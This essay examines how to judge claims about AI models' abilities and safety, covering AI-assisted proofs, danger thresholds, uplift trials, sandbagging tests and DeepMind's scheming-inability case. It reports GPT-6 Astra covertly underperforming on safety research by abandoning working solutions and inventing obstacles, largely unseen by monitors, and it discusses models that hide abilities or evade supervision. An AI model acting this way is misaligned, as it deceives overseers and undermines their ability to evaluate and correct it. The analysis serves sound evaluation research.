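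A literature search can't find unpublished work. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof, written with Alpöge and several AI models, that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Anyone searching a day earlier would have missed it. OpenAI had contacted the two mathematicians after finishing its own proof, and it acknowledges that they were first on that problem. The search therefore needs to include asking active researchers before an announcement.

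### What people supplied

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is fairly detailed about the human contribution. Smithsonian magazine wrote that the agents worked "largely autonomously", but according to OpenAI, its staff:

- started the effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved
- gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, some to prove and some to disprove
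- moved agents to Navier–Stokes after others had solved a version of the Euler problem, and gave them that solution
- used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others
- switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through

OpenAI's staff decided where to look and when to concentrate the effort, which is much of what a research director does, though none of these steps required them to supply the key mathematical idea. To test how much this mattered, OpenAI could run an ablation in which the same model gets only the problem statement, the same budget and an internet archive that ends before September, and then works without human guidance.

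Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had been putting into Codex throughout their project. He says he got no answer about training, but that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and isn't accusing anyone. According to Scientific American, he could not explain how OpenAI had reconstructed the details of his and Alpöge's approach so quickly.

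OpenAI first wrote that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work. It added that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. That period includes August, when the pair proved their Euler result. But read literally, the denial doesn't cover Buckmaster's earlier prompts or any of Alpöge's.

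The mathematics gives OpenAI some support. Its Euler proof concerns a fluid with no outside force, while the pair's involves one, and OpenAI says that the arguments differ significantly. Both teams also relied on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work, which could explain any similarity. But a model could pick up a hint from someone's drafts and still write a different proof. An outsider with access to the training records could determine whether this happened.

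The argument over authorship and how OpenAI treated the two mathematicians matters a great deal to them, but it has no bearing on what the model can do. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, denied trying to deprive Alpöge of credit and apologised for one remark.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the public account of who did what comes from Alpöge. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's four-page note describes discovering the proof while "working with Claude". Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as having guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A mathematician gives up a lot of credit by saying this, which makes it more believable, but Alpöge's employer sells Claude. The Lean certification doesn't show who contributed what. Until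 outsiders can read the full record, the safest description is that an expert number theorist and Claude proved the hypothesis together. This description doesn't establish what Claude would have achieved alone or with a less expert partner.

Even people inside a company can misjudge how much a model contributed to a result. When Anthropic examined its staff's early claims about Mythos Preview's research, the model's contributions looked smaller than first claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. In others, it was less clear who deserved credit once the company had reconstructed the full timeline. These employees could consult their colleagues and the records, so an outsider who has only a launch post should be even more cautious.

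A useful log would contain every prompt, file and correction that people supplied, with dates, along with the model's failed attempts. Anthropic published dated extracts from Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning on August 7, with some passages cut short. Extracts like these show how the model worked, but the company chose them, and the parts it left out could include human help that saved the project. A developer that wants to keep its methods secret could show the whole log to an independent mathematician.

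### One success and an unknown number of failures

A single proof refutes the claim that a system can't solve a given kind of problem, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. If one company's model solves 10 of the 20 problems it tries and another's solves 10 of 2,000, both companies can announce ten solutions, though the success rates are 50% and 0.5%. Likewise, readers can't calculate a success rate from OpenAI's 722 papers without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried.

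Failed attempts matter less in mathematics than in most fields because a computer can recognise a correct proof. Even if each attempt has only a one in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the company can discard the failures. Success on famous open problems is therefore weak evidence of reliability in work where nobody can easily check the answer.

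OpenAI disclosed more about its Navier–Stokes effort than a typical announcement would:

| Question | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Which problems did the system try? | All the open Millennium problems, "a few other high-impact problems" and some easier ones |
| What happened to the others? | Agents solved a version of the Euler problem, and OpenAI then moved agents off the other Millennium problems |
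| How large was the effort? | About 10,000 agents at once in the successful group, and 88 hours from the first launch to the proof |
| How much did the model write? | About 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems |
| What did it cost? | Several million dollars, by Bubeck's estimate in Quanta Magazine |
| Can customers use the same model? | No, it was an internal model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra |

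These figures still don't give a success rate. The system solved one of the six open Millennium problems, but OpenAI stopped much of the work on the other five early and concentrated on the one that looked most promising. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already done much of the work on that problem. The system might do far worse on a problem where nobody has found a good approach.

The cost of a success should include the cost of the failures. Navier–Stokes took 130 billion tokens, but someone who didn't know in advance which problem would be solved would have had to pay for all 300 billion used across the problems attempted. Even several million dollars is cheap for solving a Millennium problem, but it would be too much for a routine result.

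A developer that wants to show general ability can let outside mathematicians choose, for example, 50 open problems from several fields. The developer would set the budget and the rules for human help in advance, then publish the outcome and cost of every attempt. Solving five of the 50 would attract less attention than proving the Riemann hypothesis, but it would show much better how the model is likely to do on the next problem.

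## Claims that a model is dangerous, and claims that it is not

As with open problems in mathematics, a single success proves that a model has a dangerous ability. But a model that fails to break into a well-defended network may lack the ability, or the testers may have chosen poor tools, stopped too early or had bad luck.

The effect of luck is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a model makes 12 independent attacks on a network. If all 12 succeed, the testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 78%, since a model with a lower rate would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. If all 12 fail, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 22%. A criminal using a model with a 22% success rate would probably get in within three attempts. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and at a 1% rate, a criminal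 who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting in.

These limits apply only to the scaffold, prompts and budget that the testers used. A thousand failures with a bad scaffold are weak evidence that the model would fail with a good one.

To confirm a success, testers only have to check that the target was as hard as claimed, that nobody supplied the key step, and that the model didn't recall a published answer. They would have to rule out every better way of using the model to show that it can't do something.

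### How developers decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, while a Critical one could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

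OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets warning thresholds for them in advance. A group of company leaders reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests. OpenAI's top leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. If no score crosses its threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability without asking for deeper tests. The reliability of that conclusion depends heavily on how well the automated tests bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI's rules call for testing with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

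Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards (ASL-3), designed for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out this capability, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had it.

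By April 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had stopped organising its reports around tests that "rule out" a danger. It wrote that it was hard to be confident whether any model passes the threshold for helping with known biological weapons, and it applied the safeguards anyway. It concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons far worse than past catastrophes. But it conceded that, on a very literal reading of that threshold, this model and many others already gave "significant help" to the people it describes. Anthropic judged the model against a stricter meaning, roughly continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably reword the policy. The stricter meaning is sensible and resembles an earlier version of the policy, but a threshold offers outsiders little protection if the company reinterprets it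 while applying it.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Each level has an alert threshold set below it. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the models the company develops before the next scheduled test will stay below the critical level.

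OpenAI has used the "cannot rule out" standard most visibly in cybersecurity. On one hacking exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach the High level. On August 7, after only a few days of striking internal results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same reasoning to Astra and the Critical level. The company restricted the model's network access and extended monitoring to all its work as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

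Acting on doubt was reasonable under the error-cost rule, and it gave OpenAI more than three weeks of extra caution. But "cannot rule out" is a weak standard because it has no number attached. No test rules out an ability completely, so the phrase, taken literally, would cover every model. In practice, a company stops worrying at some probability it doesn't disclose, and it can worry more about hacking than about biology without explaining why.

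The written rules also leave companies discretion when they matter most. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. The framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still preparing another version on August 18, eleven days after its warning about Astra. By then the company had paused only some of its work on Astra. Since it had not yet declared the model Critical, it could argue that the full halt did not apply. When it did declare Astra Critical, it said in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient.

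Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted each rival's best practices would have scored 54%, so the low marks don't come only from an impossible standard. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The grades involve judgement, cover written policies rather than conduct, and predate Anthropic's current policy.

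### What the model adds to existing tools

*Marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools, depends on how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success and how many more people would try.

Whether a model seems dangerous depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's biology tests use the tools of 2023. If an amateur has a 1% chance of success with the older tools and five successive models each add two percentage points, a company might find each model's increase over its predecessor tolerable, even though the fifth model adds ten points over the older tools.

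A fixed baseline can also overstate how much restricting one model would help. If criminals can already download the fourth model, withholding the fifth prevents only two of the ten points. A regulator can compare a model with the old tools to judge whether its ability is dangerous, and with the tools criminals have today to judge whether restricting it would help.

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. These conditions are stricter than a simple comparison with competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry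 as each company points to another to justify its own.

### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure marginal risk in biology is an *uplift trial*. Researchers randomly assign people to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone, then compare how well the two groups do. Random assignment keeps the more skilled or motivated people from ending up mostly in the group with the model.

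The results differ greatly between writing and laboratory work. In a small trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with the models were about 4.2 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

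*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory study that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

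The null result from that trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the AI group's completion rate had reached about 22%, more than triple the other group's. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes both no help and a good deal of help.

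The contrast still makes sense, because a model can supply knowledge more easily than manual skill or the experience to notice that a culture has gone wrong. Some participants may also have used the models badly, since in the Scale AI and SecureBio study the models working alone often beat the novices they were helping. Every model in the laboratory trial dates from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

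Anthropic also ran trials for Mythos Preview, in which the model improved people's written protocols for a difficult virus already described in the literature. In a harder exercise, biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios. Neither they nor the model working as an agent produced a plan without critical flaws, but experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones. These results support Anthropic's view that the model multiplies skills people already have. They are less reassuring about experts who use the model, and Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much the model might speed up their work.

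### The December 2026 network test

The strongest outside evidence for a danger claim so far is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes an attack on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Its fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

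AISI did not plant a way in, so the models had to find routes that the designers had not intended. This took original security research, and no human helped them. In many other simulations, the designers leave a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find, so a success partly shows that the model can follow a prepared route.

AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. A model qualifies for that rating if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's September evidence for the first criterion was thin, because it described successful attacks on only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, in assessments led by experts. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second.

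The institute's test had four main limits, which matter for different claims:

| Limit | What it weakens |
|---|---|
| AISI switched the models' cybersecurity safeguards off | Any claim about what the public versions will do |
| Nobody was defending the network | Any claim about companies with an active security team |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | The claim that they could break in from the intended starting point |
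| All the runs attacked one simulated network | Any claim about how many real networks are vulnerable |

Switching the safeguards off was the right choice for measuring ability, since attackers may find ways around them. The setup error is a bigger problem because it may have made the test conditions unfair. If Sol had the same advantage, the comparison between the models still holds, but AISI would need to repeat some runs without the error to show how much it helped, which would be cheap at $168 per run.

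Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a less one-sided picture. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, Elite. This may not mark the limit of Astra's ability, because the difficulty labels don't seem to predict where Sol fails, which did no better on easy challenges than on medium (15%) or hard ones.

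A government can respond before settling all this. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance testers get from a model and the best anyone could get. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody knows the best possible performance. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the scaffold. A tester who had stopped before that change could not have seen the gap.

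OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound, but a lower bound can't show that a model is below a danger threshold unless the testers add a margin. If the threshold is 60% and the model scores 40%, a later relative improvement of 30% would bring the score to 52%, still below the threshold, but an improvement like Sol's would take it far past. Developers could publish how much their models' scores have risen after release, so readers can judge whether a margin is wide enough.

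Testers can also check whether doubling the budget or adding a second team still raises the score. If it does, they have not reached the model's limit. Another warning sign is a stronger model scoring below a weaker one. Mythos Preview did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on one of Anthropic's biology tests, though it matched or beat them on most others. The lower score may be due to chance or a real weakness, but the test may also have drawn out less of the newer model's ability.

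Evaluators can check a test that finds no sign of an ability by running it on a model they know has that ability, as chemists check a test on a sample they know contains the substance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from AISI and its collaborators, used models trained to sandbag, that is, to hide their abilities by deliberately doing worse on tests. Prompting did not reliably reveal the hidden abilities. Further training did, even with a single correct demonstration, though it sometimes improved honest models as well. A claim that a model lacks an ability is therefore much weaker if evaluators only prompted the model than if they also trained it.

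### Models that underperform without saying so

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. Sol showed essentially no gap.

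The drop came with signs of ethical doubt in the model. OpenAI thinks Astra could arguably have refused some of the tasks openly, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning (training by reward), but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

The experiment shows that a current model's effort can depend on what it takes the work to be for, and a danger test might raise similar doubts. But the experiment did not test dangerous abilities, so it doesn't show that Astra held back on its biology or hacking tests. If a safety decision had depended on a threshold of 15%, the description alone would have changed the outcome. Testers would need about 490 separate, independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10%.

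OpenAI's framework says that when a model may be sandbagging, the company should either overcome the sandbagging or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. OpenAI made such an estimate for Astra's biology questions by counting every refusal as a correct answer. That method works because refusals are visible. If a model instead writes worse code without saying so, testers have to vary the stated purpose of the task and compare the results. OpenAI could start by running this comparison on the research tasks behind its conclusion that Astra is below High for self-improvement.

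### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro based on inability. *Scheming* here means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developers intended. The argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic *situational awareness* (understanding what it is, where it is running and who is watching) and the *stealth* of a top human.
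2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one ability, not that it means well. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise the argument for being unusually explicit and DeepMind for releasing its tests. The six of them each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They say they set out to show that the system was not safe, to counter the developer's bias.

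**The need for both abilities.** DeepMind argues that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm at a company unless they are exceptionally skilled at hiding it, so an AI under similar supervision couldn't either. The reviewers found that DeepMind supports this with an analogy but no worked examples or data. As a counter-example, they cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which got through ordinary checks without anyone hiding anything. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

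How much this damages the premise depends on what "severe" means, which DeepMind's paper does not define. The reviewers counted an incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage meets that threshold, but their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million in 2012, does not. Elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and neither incident obviously qualifies. Both were also accidents, whereas a saboteur would have to know which change to make. The premise may hold for the very worst outcomes, but DeepMind has not shown that it holds for billion-dollar ones.

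DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably do what these tests measure, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. The stealth tests overlap, so they count for less than five separate pieces of evidence, and DeepMind did not show that the model was performing as well as it could. The reviewers declined to publish likelihood ratios because they found the numbers too subjective.

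DeepMind's test results may not carry over to real use. Its case covers "internal deployment", but DeepMind doesn't say whether that means a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees, or which tools and memory the model would have. A model that can't evade a supervisor in a short test might do better with weeks of stored notes. DeepMind also sets no expiry date for the case, although it is working to improve some of the skills it tested, because an assistant that understands its situation is more useful.

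Small doubts add up in an argument like this. If a regulator gives each of the three parts an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 73%. The conclusion could still be true if a part fails, but the argument would no longer show it. To be 95% confident in all three parts, the regulator would need to be more than 98% confident in each.

It is unclear whether DeepMind relied on this case to deploy the model or meant it as research. As research, it succeeded, because outsiders could find the weak points. OpenAI is still further from a finished case of its own. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that rigour like aviation's is hard to reach because each new level of capability brings surprises.

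### Whether tests can ever show that an ability is absent

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that better tests will not solve the problem, because a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They apply this argument to hidden goals, early signs that people could lose control of a system, and claims that a model's catastrophic abilities stay within limits.

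The logic is sound for a model that hides perfectly. How much it matters in practice depends on how likely a capable model is to hide from every test, because that probability limits the likelihood ratio. A regulator who starts out 5% confident that a model lacks the capability and wants to be 95% confident needs a ratio of 361, so the probability would have to be below about 0.3%. That may be a fair estimate for a weak model that can barely follow instructions, but after the results for Astra, it would be hard to defend for the newest models. Behavioural evidence of inability therefore gets weaker as models improve, even though regulators need it most then.

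Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model. *Linear probes*, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, have caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic experiments, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But outside evaluators rarely get the access needed to run them. Seth and Sankarapu admit that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter alone. A probe that works on known kinds of deception may also miss a new kind.

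They accept behavioural tests for showing that an ability is present and, often, for "narrow capability bounds". A developer could therefore make a modest claim of inability, with stated limits and an expiry date. For example, it might state that one version of a model, with a browser, a command line and $1,000 per attempt, succeeds at a specified task less than 1% of the time. The claim would lapse on the set date, or earlier if someone retrained the model, gave it better tools or reported a success. An outsider could check each part of that statement. The developer would still need evidence that the model had performed as well as it could, such as results after further training.

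The expiry date can be based on the pace of progress. AISI estimated that, before Mythos Preview, the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. If a company tests every six months and considers the ability to complete 40-hour tasks dangerous, its alert threshold should be no higher than about 16 hours. If the doubling time fell to three months, the threshold would have to drop to ten hours. DeepMind's rule of assuming that untested models stay below the critical level is safe only with this kind of margin.

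Even a short period may be too long for a safety claim to stay in force. Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released eight weeks after Sol, succeeded in every completed run. A claim that Sol could not compromise the network might still be true, but the same claim about OpenAI's best model would have lasted less than two months. Companies that build on these models also face this problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional robotics firm deciding whether to let an AI agent write its code. Among the difficulties it lists are that the agent's abilities may grow while the safety claim is still in force, and that code the agent has already written stays in the robots after the firm withdraws the agent.

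## Claims that a model has become safer

A model that can break into a company's network may still be safe to sell if it reliably refuses to do so without permission. Developers therefore make claims about behaviour as well as ability, such as that a new model refuses more harmful requests than the last one, deceives its users less, or goes beyond its instructions less often. These are claims that a treatment, usually a new round of safety training, has reduced a problem, and drug regulators have spent decades working out how to test claims of that kind.

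### What a drug trial has to show

Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug is effective, not only that it is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guide *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that such a study has to separate the drug's effect from other influences. Patients may recover on their own or feel better because someone is treating them, and a doctor who expects an improvement may see one that isn't there.

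A well-controlled clinical trial has a comparison group. Researchers usually assign patients to groups at random and keep both patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. They define the outcome and choose the analysis in advance. An AI developer that picks the prompts after seeing how the models behave, and then grades the answers itself, has none of these protections.

The FDA used to require at least two such studies in most cases. Its June 2026 draft guidance emphasises a single study plus confirmatory evidence, such as trials of similar drugs or records of how the disease develops without treatment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as the new default. The draft is not binding, however, and the law has not changed.

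The draft is also more flexible about how strong the statistical evidence must be. Drug trials usually have to meet a standard that a useless drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA may accept a weaker result when other evidence already suggests that the drug works, but warns that the usual standard may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work. Both positions are consistent with Bayes' rule. A developer's single test of its own model would not meet even the relaxed standard without an outside result or a record of real incidents to confirm it.

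### Better, or no worse

A *superiority* trial is designed to show that a new treatment is better than an old one or a placebo. A *non-inferiority* trial is designed to show only that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a *margin* the researchers fix in advance. Doctors use non-inferiority trials mainly when an effective treatment exists and giving patients a placebo would put them at risk.

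The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier placebo-controlled trials, an older drug, streptokinase, had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 on a cautious estimate. A new drug had to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the reteplase trial had to rule out, with 95% confidence, a margin of more than 1.05 extra deaths per 100 patients compared with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

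A developer that makes a model cheaper or faster and says it is "just as safe" is making a non-inferiority claim, which means the new model is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose the old model complies with 2% of harmful requests and the developer sets a margin of half a percentage point. If the new model's true rate is also 2%, the developer needs to test each model on about 12,300 requests to have an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority. With 500 requests per model, a test could find no significant difference and still not rule out a rise of 1.7 percentage points, which would nearly double the rate.

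Even a large trial cannot show which model is safer if its harmful requests are so crude that every model refuses them, because a dangerous model will score the same as a safe one. Drug regulators say that a trial has *assay sensitivity* if it could have detected a difference of a given size. If a trial is meant to show that two drugs perform alike, FDA rules require its report to address this, since similar results can mean either that both drugs work or that neither does.

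Medical researchers comparing a new drug with an old one often can't check directly whether their trial would detect an ineffective drug, because doing so requires a placebo group, which they left out for ethical reasons. AI testers can make the equivalent check by running a version of the model without its safety training in a contained setting. If the test can't distinguish that version from the old model, it can't show that the new model is as safe as the old one.

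Poor measurement and lost data tend to blur the difference between treatments. This makes it harder for a company to show in a superiority trial that its treatment is better, but it can produce a false success in a non-inferiority trial. An AI developer that claims its model is "no less safe" can therefore benefit from its own sloppy grading.

The FDA's guide covers effectiveness and does not address using non-inferiority trials to assess a drug's safety. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does cover the "non-inferiority of risk profiles". In AI, the margin is harder to justify than it was for reteplase, because there is rarely a series of earlier trials showing how much harm the old model's safety training prevents.

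### A trial of "safer than the last model"

A developer could adapt the drug trial as follows:

1. Before testing, write down the harm, the main measure, the number of trials and any margin.
2. Collect fresh prompts that neither model has trained on, and give both models the same ones.
3. Assign attackers to the models at random, with equal time and tools, and let them adapt to whatever the model does.
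4. Remove the models' names before independent graders see the answers.
5. Measure usefulness on harmless requests in the same trial.
6. Include a model that testers know to be unsafe, to check that the test can detect danger.

Fresh prompts matter because developers often collect the requests on which the old model failed and try them on the new one. A model with a 1% chance of failing on each of 10,000 prompts will fail about 100 times. If testers rerun the same model on those 100 prompts, it will fail about once, and the developer could report a 99% drop in failures even though the model has not changed. The same effect occurs in medical studies that enrol patients when their symptoms are at their worst, because many of them would improve without treatment.

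Attacks that people developed against the old model create a similar bias, since they exploit that model's weaknesses. Attackers should be free to look for the new model's weaknesses too. They also learn with practice, so someone who always attacks the old model first will bring more experience to the new one. To avoid this, testers can use separate teams or randomise the order.

Usefulness belongs in the same trial because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. Suppose a developer has two candidates to replace its current model:

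| | Current model | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it answers | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless requests it refuses | 3% | 15% | 4% |

Both candidates are safer by the first measure. If the developer had allowed usefulness to fall by no more than two points, only B would pass, provided the test was large enough. The trial therefore tests for superiority on harm and non-inferiority on usefulness. Test sets for usefulness already exist; XSTest, for example, includes 250 safe prompts designed to catch models that refuse too much.

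OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never strayed beyond its permitted target needs the same check, because an agent that gave up at the first obstacle would never stray either. The result is more impressive if Astra also completed at least as many of the achievable tasks as Sol.

### How many clean trials a rare failure takes

Some failures matter even if they are very rare. If a model gets a million requests of a certain kind each week and fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, it fails 100 times a week.

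Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the testers can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the testers need about 47,000 trials.

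Showing that a new model fails less often than an old one takes many trials when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 235,000 trials per model. Even then, they would expect only about 47 failures from the old model and 24 from the new one.

| Rate | Clean trials needed to show that a model is below it | Trials per model needed to detect a fall to it from twice that rate |
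|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 235,000 |

Testing both models on the same prompts with a paired significance test reduces the second figure only if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

Most public tests are much smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated that eight of them would each have between a 15% and 59% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, had a 23% chance.

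Kaur nevertheless defends such tests against critics who call them nearly worthless. If a regulator is deciding whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean run on 520 independent prompts is 14 times more likely at the lower rate, which is fairly strong evidence for it. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run is only 1.3 times more likely at the lower rate. A developer with a clean run on AdvBench can therefore say that the rate is below about 1 in 174 for prompts like these, which is more informative than reporting no harmful answers.

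But the prompts are rarely independent, because authors often write many variations of the same request. If 30,000 prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 8,800 independent prompts. The upper limit is then roughly 1 in 2,900 rather than 1 in 10,000.

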